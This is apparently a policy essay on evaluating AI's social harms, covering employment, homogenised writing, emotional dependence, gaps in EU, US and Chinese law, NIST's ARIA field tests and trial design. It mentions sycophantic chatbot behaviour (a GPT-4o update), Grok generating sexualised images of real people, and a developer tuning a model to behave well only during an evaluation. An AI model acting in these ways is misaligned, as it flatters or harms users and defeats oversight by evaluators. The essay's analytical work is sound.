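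Similar outputs raise the same problem, because withdrawing one model would do little for variety if its users moved to another that suggested the same metaphors. But a developer can measure its own model's contribution by giving it the same request 1,000 times and comparing the answers with those of other models and of people. The developer can complete this capability test before release. It shows how much the model could add to the sameness of public writing, but doesn't predict the actual effect.

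Researchers can sometimes isolate one company's effect after release. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o reached only that company's users and lasted a few days, so someone with access to the usage data could have compared users' behaviour before, during and after it. A developer can also introduce a feature in some randomly chosen regions before others and compare the results. These comparisons work best for sudden changes with quick results. They are less useful for studying a gradual fall in the hiring of trainees while several companies release new models every few months.

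How much evidence is needed depends on what the law does with the result. A regulator that wants to fine a company or recall its model over lost jobs needs good evidence that the model caused the losses. A duty to publish a forecast or collect data requires much less evidence, since the company only has to show that its model could plausibly contribute. Legislators could impose such a duty on every large developer without deciding how much each had contributed to the harm.

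### What a developer can provide and what needs a public body

Before release, a developer could provide a forecast, baseline data and an indicator to watch. It knows the model's abilities and price, and often how people used the previous version. For the two examples, the work could divide like this:

| | Employment of young workers | Similarity of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's forecast | Which entry-level tasks employers could hand over, and the expected change in hiring within two years | How much the outputs of people who use the model will converge |
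| Developer's baseline | Tasks that users of the previous version already hand over | Repeated answers to a fixed set of open-ended requests |
| Indicator to watch | Hiring of people aged 22 to 25 in named occupations | Average similarity between answers, within and across models |
| Public body's measurement | Employment by age, occupation and AI use across all employers | Variety in published work and school essays over several years |

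The regulator would compare a forecast of this kind with what happens after release, so it isn't a test that a model can pass or fail beforehand. A developer might predict that hiring of young customer-service staff will fall 5% to 10% behind hiring of other young workers within two years. If the gap reached 25%, the regulator would have a reason to investigate, even though it couldn't yet attribute the gap to the model. Developers have an incentive to predict small effects, so someone else should check their assumptions. The regulator could also compare forecasts from several companies.

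Only a public body could measure AI's effect on employment across a whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data set would cover all employment at frequent intervals and include each worker's age and occupation. Without full coverage, researchers can't tell whether young people have lost jobs or moved to firms outside the sample. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* also calls for detailed data on how workplaces use AI, to separate the effect of AI from that of remote work. A statistical agency could add questions about both to its employer surveys and link the answers to payroll or tax records. It could also combine usage data from competing developers if the law gave it access.

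A national agency can also measure effects on people who have never used the model, such as those who would have applied for jobs that employers no longer advertise. But it would have to start early, because once employers have reorganised their work around a model, nobody can find out how they would have hired without it.

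## The case for keeping frontier testing laws narrow

A legislator could accept all the evidence about users, jobs and public life and still want frontier testing laws to cover only a few catastrophic risks. The usual reason is a division of labour: developers test for dangers that nobody can correct afterwards, and other laws deal with what people and businesses do with the models. This defence has four premises, and their supporters disagree about much else:

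- Some harms are catastrophic and irreversible, so developers must test for them before release. Wang and colleagues are generally sceptical of rules aimed at models, but they make an exception here because it may be too late to act once the harm is visible.
- Other harms depend on context, which the business that deploys a model knows better than its developer. The analyst Anton Leicht argues that countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how businesses deploy models, according to Schwab and colleagues.
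- Existing laws already cover ordinary and social harms. Wang and colleagues cite Jack Corrigan and Owen Daniels, who favour adapting existing laws, as holders of this view.
- Broad duties produce paperwork and burden smaller developers. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, want regulators to consider more kinds of risk. But they accept that a legislature may limit duties to spare smaller companies, draw a clear line or focus enforcement.

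### Harms that nobody can undo

The case for testing models before release is convincing when the risk is an engineered virus, because withdrawing a model would not stop an epidemic that had already begun. Wang and colleagues compare this risk to a nuclear meltdown, which regulators try to prevent by controlling materials and facilities. Schwab and colleagues add that a model acquires its dangerous capabilities in training and every product built on it inherits them, so examining any single product may not reveal them.

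But this doesn't show that testing for other harms can wait. A suicide is as irreversible as a death in an epidemic. An epidemic may kill very many people before anyone can respond, whereas a company could in principle notice the first few suicides and change its model. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because the change in behaviour was obvious. When a harm builds up over months, there is no such obvious change, and millions of people may be using the model before anyone notices.

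Developers can also easily test for some lesser harms before release. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X asked its chatbot Grok to undress real people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. A developer can check whether a model will fulfill such requests without recruiting any users. Wang and colleagues think a law could reasonably require image generators to block them, because the harm is immediate, easy to cause and hard to reverse. Yet this harm falls outside the American definition of catastrophic risk. Irreversibility is a good reason to test for catastrophes, but it doesn't justify testing only for them.

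### Who knows the context

Wang and colleagues explain why lawyers hesitate to blame the maker of a general-purpose product. Liability usually depends on whether the maker could foresee the harm, and the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee many of its uses. Similarly, courts don't hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise by phone.

Many business customers know more than the developer about the setting where a model will be used. For example, a hospital that buys access to a model to summarise patients' notes knows how tired its night staff are and which mistakes would be dangerous, and the developer doesn't. The hospital should therefore test whether its nurses catch the model's errors.

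The premise that deployers know more about the context than developers do is much weaker when the developer runs the product itself. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT, designs the interface, decides how warm the replies should be and holds the conversation records.

Even a separate deployer may know too little. A five-person company that builds a companionship app can interview its users, but it can't find out how an update changed the model's training or whether users of other apps have the same problems. Wang and colleagues argue that developers have some responsibility for how others use their models, because a few developers control the core technology and have great market power.

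They also explain why a court would find it hard to divide the blame. Under an American doctrine, the supplier of a component is liable only if the component is defective, if fitting it into the product makes it defective, or if the supplier takes a substantial part in fitting it. The doctrine assumes that a court can tell the component from the finished product. A customer who fine-tunes a model changes the component itself, so the court would have to work out whose changes caused the harm.

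### Who must evaluate emotional support?

The easiest way to check the claim that other laws cover ordinary harms is with a single case. After his marriage ends, a 45-year-old man starts spending an hour every evening typing to a general-purpose assistant about his day and his former wife. He has no diagnosis, isn't suicidal and never asks the assistant to search the web. The assistant replies warmly and usually takes his side. After six months, he has stopped phoning his sister.

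The American frontier laws do not cover this harm, and a signatory of the EU Code could decide that it isn't a systemic risk. The table shows how four other sets of duties would apply if he lived in the EU, California or China.

| Law | When it applies | What someone must evaluate | Does it cover his conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | From December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products | The system's performance and risks | Probably not |
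| EU Digital Services Act | From January 2027 for ChatGPT | Systemic risks, including those to mental well-being | Disputed |
| California's SB 243 | Since January 2026 | No study of users; yearly counts of crisis referrals from July 2027 | Probably |
| China's rules on human-like services | Since July 2026 | The safety of the service | Depends on whether the assistant counts as offering emotional interaction |

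Only the Digital Services Act and the Chinese rules might require a company to evaluate how the conversations affect him, and it is unclear whether either covers a general-purpose assistant used in this way.

#### High-risk rules in the AI Act

The high-risk rules contain the EU's most detailed testing duties for AI products. A provider must test its system against metrics and thresholds that it has set in advance to suit the system's intended purpose. The rules cover listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An amending law postponed the rules by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for the regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

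Emotional support is not a listed use. A chatbot sold to treat depression could count as a medical device, depending on the purpose its maker declares. A general-purpose assistant can give much the same comfort without being sold as a treatment.

The list does include emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. An assistant that recognised the man's sadness from his typed words would fall outside this definition. If he spoke to it instead, and its maker intended it to infer his mood from his voice, the high-risk rules could apply and require testing.

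The Act also requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. They must identify who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to those people and the arrangements for human oversight. The duty falls mainly on public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers. It doesn't apply to a man using an assistant at home. A public counselling service that gave him the same assistant might not need an assessment either, because the assistant might not be high-risk.

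#### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in that group. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI must assess systemic risks that include harm to users' physical and mental well-being. Hacker and colleagues note that the DSA explicitly acknowledges behavioural addiction, which is close to the man's problem.

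However, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Under this designation, according to Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, the DSA should cover a user's request for the names of local candidates but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. The man's conversations are even less like search.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that the DSA duty could cover ChatGPT's chat function, because the duty extends to a service's "related systems" and the chat function is arguably one. The Commission has also said it can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and its related systems, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) proposes treating ChatGPT as a hybrid, partly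 because people can hold persistent conversations with it.

The Commission may not go this far. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped prepare the DSA, told Politico that some of the chatbot's risks fall outside the strictest duties, according to Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT je podle EU vyhledávač*.

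Companies have also differed in what they assess. X published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok, although it was built into the network. Vergnolle argues that the DSA required X to include Grok, and the Commission is investigating. Google added unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its 2026 assessment, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). OpenAI could follow Google's example without waiting for a ruling on the chat function.

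Even then, OpenAI might not have to study any users. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the company must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" risks from the service's design, functioning and use. The DSA does not prescribe an experiment, so OpenAI might rely on complaints, published research and the judgement of its staff. It could use these to identify emotional dependence as a risk without establishing whether ChatGPT causes it.

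The DSA and the AI Act could also leave a gap between them. Hacker and colleagues explain that, for models built into very large platforms and search engines, recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a company that meets its DSA duties has also met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless the model creates significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover. OpenAI could tell the AI Office that its DSA assessment deals with mental health, and tell DSA enforcers that its DSA designation covers only search. The exception in the recital should prevent this, but only if the two teams compare what OpenAI has told them.

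#### California and China

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general-purpose assistant that remembers earlier conversations probably meets the definition, although its maker might disagree.

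The operator must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and must publish details of it. From July 2027 it must also report each year how often it referred users to crisis services. Several of the other protections apply only to minors. For an adult who isn't suicidal, the law mainly requires the operator to make clear that the chatbot is not human if he might reasonably think it is. The law doesn't require anyone to find out whether the conversations are making him lonelier.

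China's approach comes closer to evaluating the effect on the user. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with people. The rules would require providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. Providers would also have to conduct a security assessment at launch and another when a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. A company could argue that its general-purpose assistant is a tool and doesn't offer emotional interaction, but that argument is hard to sustain if the assistant comforts someone every evening.

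The drawback is privacy, because a provider must judge the emotional state of people who never agreed to be studied. A trial with a few thousand volunteers would intrude on fewer people and provide better evidence of what causes dependence, but it would not help the provider notice that a particular user was in trouble.

#### Lawsuits after harm

People and governments can also go to court. On 23 October 2026 Texas sued OpenAI under consumer-protection and child-protection laws, alleging that it misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and harmed minors. The allegations are untested. According to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*, the state also wants a court-approved independent evaluator to review and approve any new model before OpenAI releases it to Texans. A judge could therefore impose a requirement that none of the state frontier laws contains.

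But rules written for human professionals may not apply to a chatbot that does similar work. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI told a federal court in California that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats of violence. The lonely man would also have little to sue over. He has lost touch with his sister, and he may believe the assistant is helping.

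### Paperwork and smaller developers

Experience with the DSA partly supports the complaint about paperwork. Scott and Jahangir found that most risk reports grew longer in 2026, and that several companies changed how they scored risks, which made it harder to compare one year with the next. The auditors of TikTok and Shein declined to judge areas that officials were already investigating. AliExpress rated fraud on its marketplace as "very low", although its auditor found that the company had not shown that its safeguards against illegal and unsafe products were effective enough. Vergnolle reports that X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

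Companies choose and pay their own auditors, which is a weakness, but some auditors still publicly disagreed with their clients. Pornhub's auditor rejected the company's reasons for not checking every visitor's age and found it non-compliant for the second year in a row. Outside readers therefore learn more from the audit and the company's assessment together than from the assessment alone.

The paperwork problem is a good argument against open-ended risk assessments, but a weaker one against specific measurements. Suppose a law required the largest chatbot companies to follow 2,000 regular users for three months and publish how their scores on a standard loneliness scale changed. The report could be short, and readers could compare results across companies and years. A narrow law can also produce a lot of paperwork, as California's does by requiring developers to describe their own procedures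 on ten topics.

The burden on smaller developers is a reason to limit which companies a law covers, rather than which harms. Hacker and colleagues criticise the AI Act for confusing the two. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced capabilities, which implies that less capable models can't pose such a risk, although people have used older image models to make sexualised pictures of others. Hacker and colleagues would define the risk separately and then state openly which companies must deal with it.

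The DSA shows that this can work. It covers a wide range of harms but places its heaviest duties on only 28 services, Business Standard reports. A legislature could require only developers above a similar threshold to study their users, which would exempt a start-up with 50,000 customers. A longer list of harms would still take money and management time from each large developer, and might distract it from testing for weapons risks, but companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to hire psychologists as well as virologists.

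### Duties on uses instead of models

Wang and colleagues provide a better argument for keeping model tests narrow. They doubt that regulation can rely much on evaluating a general-purpose model before release. Their example is California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. They object that this assessment doesn't account for how people interact with the model, how a business sets it up or how an organisation acts on its answers. Even when two businesses use a model for seemingly the same task, their prompts or fine-tuning may make it behave very differently.

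If a developer added human participants to its model test by recruiting 1,000 people to chat with a new model, it would learn about only one group using one product for one purpose. Covering 20 purposes, three age groups and five languages separately would take 300 studies, and the results could change as soon as a customer fine-tuned the model. If Wang and colleagues are right, adding layers to a model test would make it more expensive without solving the problem.

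Regulating uses and effects instead would give evaluators a definite task. For emotional support, a regulator could specify which users to study, what outcome to measure and what to compare it with. The company that runs the product would do the study, even if it had not trained the model.

Wang and colleagues would still allow rules based on a model's technical properties when three conditions are met:

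- Regulating uses and consequences is demonstrably impractical.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

Biological weapons plausibly meet all three, while emotional dependence probably fails the first because a regulator can address the product directly. Wang and colleagues therefore support a narrow law on models combined with duties on uses, rather than the narrow law alone.

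They also ask regulators to look at the whole "risk chain", the steps from a harmful intention to the harm itself. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as advice, so a government can also screen orders and license researchers. The chain for emotional dependence is much shorter. A user reads the reply and feels understood, with no supplier or laboratory involved, so the product itself is the main place to intervene.

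A legal duty that applies only to certain uses of a product needs a reliable way to identify those uses. If the duty depends on the product's declared purpose, a company can avoid it by never mentioning emotional support. A legislature could instead base the duty on how people use the product, for example by applying it once a million people in the EU regularly use the product for emotional support. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. If 1% of them regularly used ChatGPT for emotional support, that would be about 1.6 million people.

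Companies might also change their products to escape a category. Wang and colleagues describe how EU rules on genetically modified crops applied to one laboratory technique, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky. Before the Chinese rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable their human-like custom agents, the South China Morning Post reported in July 2026. That may protect users, but if they took the same conversations to a general-purpose assistant, the harm could continue outside the category. A duty based on how people actually use a product would be harder to avoid.

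### What remains if all four premises are true

Regulators would lack evidence about harms that develop slowly even if catastrophes do need special treatment, deployers know the context best, other laws prohibit the remaining harms and broad duties cost too much. To enforce a prohibition, an official has to show that the harm occurred and that the product caused it. If no company has to measure loneliness among its users, the official may have only a few complaints, mostly about the worst cases.

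This division of labour would also leave no one responsible for harms spread over many products. For example, 40 companionship apps might run on the same model and have two million EU users each. Each app would be far below the DSA's threshold of 45 million users, although together they could have up to 80 million. If an update made the model slightly more likely to discourage people from seeing their friends, each company would see only a small change that could be due to chance. The developer might be able to detect the pattern by combining the companies' data, but it would be allowed to leave the matter to its customers.

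Deployers' knowledge of context helps even less in assessing effects on people who never use the product. The AI Act's high-risk rules cover software that ranks job applicants, but they don't require anyone to count the jobs that employers have stopped advertising. An employer that replaces its trainees with a model knows how many people it no longer hires, but it can't tell whether those people found work elsewhere. No testing law requires the developer to help anyone find out.

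## Field trials before and during release

A company could gather some of this missing evidence by testing its product with a limited number of people before releasing it to everyone. In a field test, evaluators observe ordinary users doing realistic tasks in realistic conditions. Unlike most experiments on persuasion or loneliness, a field test concerns one particular product, so its result can affect whether and how the company releases it.

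### Recording outcomes as well as outputs

*Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, describes a hypothetical field test in a high school. The evaluators want to know whether pupils aged 14 to 16 rely too much on a chatbot that writes and marks English quizzes. They first talk to teachers, pupils and school leaders, and define over-reliance in terms of behaviour they can observe. Pupils then take a grammar quiz with the chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes without the evaluators intervening. Afterwards, the evaluators use the pupils' answers and messages to score each pupil against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the pupil objects when the chatbot marks a correct answer as wrong.

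A benchmark could count the chatbot's marking errors, which are outputs, but it would not measure outcomes, such as what pupils do about those errors. To find out whether the chatbot makes pupils more deferential, the evaluators would also need a control group, because pupils might defer just as often to a printed answer key with the same mistakes.

For the tenant's chatbot, the output is what it tells her about notice periods, and the outcome is the date she puts in her letter to the landlord. Evaluators could recruit 1,000 tenants, give half of them the chatbot and the other half a government advice page, and count how many in each group write the correct date.

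### NIST's ARIA programme

In spring 2024 the US standards agency NIST launched a programme of this kind called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, set out three levels of testing for each application that a company submits:

- In model testing, evaluators use a fixed set of prompts to check that the application does what its maker claims.
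- In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules.
- In field testing, people use it normally, and evaluators look for good and bad effects.

For ARIA, NIST recruits the testers and supplies the test environment, but it doesn't set a pass mark. ARIA isn't a certification programme either, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The pilot had three scenarios, each a harmless substitute for a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, users asked about a series without wanting to learn how it ends. The spoilers represented information that a chatbot should withhold, such as personal data or dangerous instructions. Meal Planner, in which users had dietary restrictions, represented risks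 from personalisation, such as harmful bias. Pathfinder, a travel planner, represented the risk that a model confidently states something false.

Field testers began with a conversation on any topic they liked. Then, in each scenario, they chatted until they felt they had the information they needed and filled in a questionnaire. It asked how helpful and accurate the application was, whether they trusted it, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Seven annotators judged 508 dialogues from all three levels of testing. Judging the dialogues was difficult even with harmless topics. In one set of 741 judgements about whether an application had broken its rules, annotators answered "unable to determine" 111 times (NIST, 2025).

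NIST combines the annotations and questionnaires in the Contextual Robustness Index, a "measurement tree". Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) explain in *Branching Out* that the raw data are at the bottom of the tree and each point above summarises the points below it. The result depends on how evaluators summarise. If one branch contains the values 1 and 3 and another contains 2 and 2, taking the average at each level gives 2 overall, while taking the highest value at each level gives 3.

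Under Greenberg and colleagues' definition, one application ranks at least as well as another only if it does at least as well at every point in the tree, so many pairs of applications will have no ranking. They say that until the method captures uncertainty better, it is better suited to describing a system than to comparing systems.

NIST published three example results for validity, meaning how well an application's output met the requirements of its intended use. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk:

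| Application and scenario | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

In each example, the overall score is the highest of the three. NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because each did a different task. But the levels gave different results for the same application. C looked far worse in model testing than with ordinary users, while B looked better in model testing. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since ordinary users may have asked for easier things than the fixed meal prompts, which included a nut allergy, a coeliac patient and a request for food that was "the more raw, the better".

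On the questionnaire, B scored 0 for revealing spoilers, the best possible score, but 5 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. It may have kept the endings secret by saying little about the series. Evaluators who tested only for leaks would have missed how unhelpful it was.

The pilot has several weaknesses as a model for a legal requirement. NIST decided which questions counted towards validity only after the testing, though it plans to do this in advance in future. The field testers said how likely they were to cook the meal, which does not show whether they would eat it and have an allergic reaction. The example scores include no control group, although NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024) had envisaged several thousand field testers in repeated sessions under test or control conditions. A single conversation about a television series can reveal very little about dependence.

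NIST had planned to add scenarios in spring 2025, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and technology professionals. But in mid-2026 the programme's resource page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, still listed only material for the pilot and a 2024 workshop. On 18 September 2026 NIST published a planning manual that explains the parts of an ARIA-style evaluation, which should make it easier for others to run one.

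Some of NIST's other recent work is closer to capability testing. A programme it launched in July scores models on datasets that developers can't see in advance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked for comments on draft guidance for uplift evaluations. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that NIST's AI centre has also agreed to help federal agencies try out models in real office work before adopting them.

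### The argument for shared testing centres

In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that field testing should become a permanent part of how society evaluates AI. They distinguish a system's immediate outputs from its second-order effects, the longer-term results of people using it. Benchmarks measure the outputs at scale, while social scientists study the effects, and no common infrastructure connects the two kinds of research.

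Schwartz and colleagues think a proper field test needs repeated sessions over days or weeks, random assignment, blinding, and a record of what people do as well as what the system says. They also think field tests are harder to contaminate than benchmarks, because no developer can predict what thousands of people will type. Red teamers can find a failure, and field testers can then show how often it occurs in normal use.

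One proposal is to set up testing hubs staffed by experts from universities, companies and civil society. Organisations would bring their questions, and independent testers would run the tests with members of the public. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, at Virginia State University, is trying something similar. Sponsors support large trials so that organisations don't each have to build their own testing system or expose their proprietary data, according to *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026).

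Schwartz and colleagues concede that this work is slower and more expensive than benchmarking, and that feedback from thousands of people doesn't automatically reveal anything about democracy or the workforce. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and might benefit from such hubs. *Reality Check* is a position paper, and it doesn't present a case in which a field test predicted harm after release better than a cheaper test did. Testing centres would need to produce that evidence early, by following up the products they had tested.

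### Staged release

Developers already limit some releases, which gives them a chance to run field trials. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over about nine months, starting with the smallest. During that period, researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found its text. The second-largest version scored 6.72 out of 10 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release the largest version. It used evidence from people to decide on the next stage, but the participants only read the text, and nobody measured what they did afterwards.

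A staged release by itself only reduces the number of people who can be harmed at first. Early users are often enthusiasts who joined a waiting list, and they may cope with a faulty product much better than later users. To turn the release into a trial, the developer would have to give access at random, measure an outcome that matters and decide beforehand which result would stop the rollout. OpenAI chose users at random for its A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but the outcome it measured was their approval.

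### Real-world testing in the EU and Singapore

Articles 57 to 61 of the EU AI Act set rules for testing AI systems on real people. Under Articles 57 to 59, each member state must provide at least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision. If the company follows the agreed plan in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaking the Act, but the company remains liable for damage.

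Article 60 allows companies to test the Act's listed high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. The company must submit a plan to the national authority and may usually go ahead if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, it must suspend or end the test if it can't reduce the danger immediately. Under Article 61, participants must normally give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time and have their data deleted.

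These safeguards are useful, but the rules only permit field trials and don't require them. The rules are written for systems with an intended purpose, such as ranking job applicants, so a general-purpose assistant that comforts a lonely man falls outside Article 60. The Act describes the aim of testing as checking that a system meets the Act's requirements, which a company could do without measuring how the participants fared. The public may never hear of a test, because only the authorities can see its entry in the EU database unless the company agrees to publish it.

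Singapore has focused on building a testing industry. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by the country's media and technology regulator, paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI, including a hospital and a bank, with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested working applications instead of bare models, and could adapt their tests to each setting. But participation was voluntary, and most of the work was technical testing of the applications' outputs.

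### How far the comparison with clinical trials goes

People who favour field trials can point to medicine, where companies have to test a drug on people before they sell it. Drug developers start with a few dozen people and move on to hundreds and then thousands only if the earlier results allow it. A chatbot company could expand its trials in the same way, and would find obvious problems before many people had used the product.

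Stopping rules would also be useful. In a large drug trial, an independent committee reviews the data during the trial and can end it early. The committee needs a rule fixed in advance, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If it checks five times and treats any result at the usual 5% level as an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. Committees therefore usually demand much stronger evidence at the early checks.

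Public registration also prevents a company from running ten trials and publishing only the two that went well. US law requires companies to register most drug trials and, with some exceptions, to report the results within a year of completion, whether or not they are favorable. Informed consent carries over from drug trials to AI trials as well, though people who know that researchers are measuring their loneliness may change their behavior, for example by phoning friends more often.

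The comparison with drugs is much weaker for the product itself. A drug has a fixed formula, a dose and a disease it is meant to treat. A chatbot has many uses, and a trial of its effect on loneliness would not show its effect on tenants' letters. Doctors also control who gets most new drugs, while anyone can open a chatbot account.

A developer may also release new versions faster than it can finish long trials. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve planned changes to a medical device's software in advance, together with the tests that the maker must run on each change. A chatbot regulator could partly solve the problem in a similar way, by agreeing that minor updates need a short test and major ones a full trial. Defining a major update would be hard, though, because a change that seems minor can make a chatbot sycophantic, as an OpenAI update did.

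### An illustrative field-testing duty

If a law required only "field testing", companies could choose an easy task and an outcome measure that makes their product look good. The table illustrates how specific a legal duty would have to be for a single harm, increased loneliness among users of a general-purpose chatbot. It is not a proposal from any legislature.

| Element | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
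| Trigger | The developer wants to change the default model, its standing instructions or its memory in a product with at least 10 million monthly users; urgent safety fixes may go out first |
| Population | Adult users whom the evaluator invites at random, plus a separate sample from the heaviest tenth of users |
| Outcome | Score on a standard loneliness scale after eight weeks, compared with users who keep the old version |
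| Sample size | 1,600 people per group who finish the trial, in each sample |
| Stopping rule | An independent committee checks the data every two weeks and stops the trial if the new version is clearly worse or seems to have caused a serious injury |
| Evaluator | A qualified body that the regulator chooses and pays from a levy on developers |
| Publication | The plan before recruitment begins, and the full results within 60 days of the end |

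The developer could release the new version to everyone if the trial ruled out an average increase in loneliness of more than 0.1 standard deviations in either sample. The formula used earlier for small effects gives a sample size of 16 / 0.1² = 1,600 per group. If the two versions affect loneliness equally, a comparison of that size has about an 80% chance of showing that any increase is below the limit. If a fifth of the participants drop out, the evaluator must recruit 2,000 per group, or 8,000 people altogether, which is less than 0.1% of the product's users.

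Heavy users need their own sample because a random sample of 1,600 would include only about 160 of them per group. With so few, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.32 standard deviations or larger in the people probably at greatest risk.

Even this trial would be far too small to detect the tiny average effects that matter across a large population. It could also miss rare but severe harm. If none of the 3,200 people who finish the trial with the new version comes to severe harm, the true rate could still be nearly 1 in 1,000, which would mean more than 9,000 people among 10 million users. Only monitoring after release could find harms that rare. The evaluator could add a third group who agree to stop using the chatbot for eight weeks, to detect loneliness that both versions cause.

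### Delay, harm to participants and control of the trial

Including recruitment and analysis, the illustrative trial would delay a release by three months or more. This delay can harm users as well as the company, for example if the new version gives safer medical advice than the old one. Competitors based elsewhere might also release similar products first, although a duty that applied to every large product in a market would reduce that problem.

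A developer could limit the delay by testing several changes in one trial, or by offering the new version to a small share of willing users while the trial runs. Changes to a product's memory or personality can alter how attached people become to it and are rarely urgent, so a three-month wait is easier to justify for them than for routine updates.

A trial may harm some participants, though an untested release would expose far more people. Deciding whom to exclude is a harder ethical problem. An ethics board might well turn away people with severe depression, and the trial would then make the product look safer than it is. Harmless substitutes such as ARIA's TV spoilers avoid the danger, but the less a substitute resembles the real risk, the weaker the evidence it provides about that risk.

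Developers would still control much of what an evaluator needs. They hold the conversation records, and only they can assign an unreleased version to users at random. A company could also tune the new version to behave well during the eight-week trial and change it afterward.

In the ARIA pilot, companies gave NIST remote access to their applications, and NIST recruited the testers and ran the sessions in its own environment. This gives the evaluator more control, but people may behave differently in a government test than when they are alone with their phones. For the illustrative duty, it would probably be better to run the trial inside the real product and give the evaluator direct access to the assignment list and the records. The evaluator should also keep a copy of the version it tested, to check whether the company releases the same one.

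## Monitoring, incident reports and outside access after release

If evaluators hold 1,000 test conversations with a chatbot and find no harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 0.3%. If a share *p* of all conversations is harmful, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n, so at the usual 95% confidence level evaluators can rule out only rates above about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

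A service that handles a billion conversations a week could pass such a test and still produce up to 3 million harmful ones each week. To lower that limit to one harmful conversation in a million, evaluators would need 3 million test conversations, all of them harmless. Even at that rate, the service could produce 1,000 harmful conversations a week.

The rule also holds only if the test conversations are a random sample of real ones and evaluators can recognise the harm. Both conditions are doubtful before release. Testers rarely use an assistant every evening for six months, and a transcript of the lonely man's first evening with his assistant would look harmless. After release, the developer has the real conversations. A harm that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would occur 10,000 times a week on this service, but 1,000 test conversations would have only about a 1% chance of including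 it.

### What OpenAI found in its users' conversations

OpenAI's October 2025 post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the percentages of ChatGPT users who show different signs of distress. The last column of the table multiplies those percentages by the 800 million weekly users the company reported that month. The groups may overlap.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of people |
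|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
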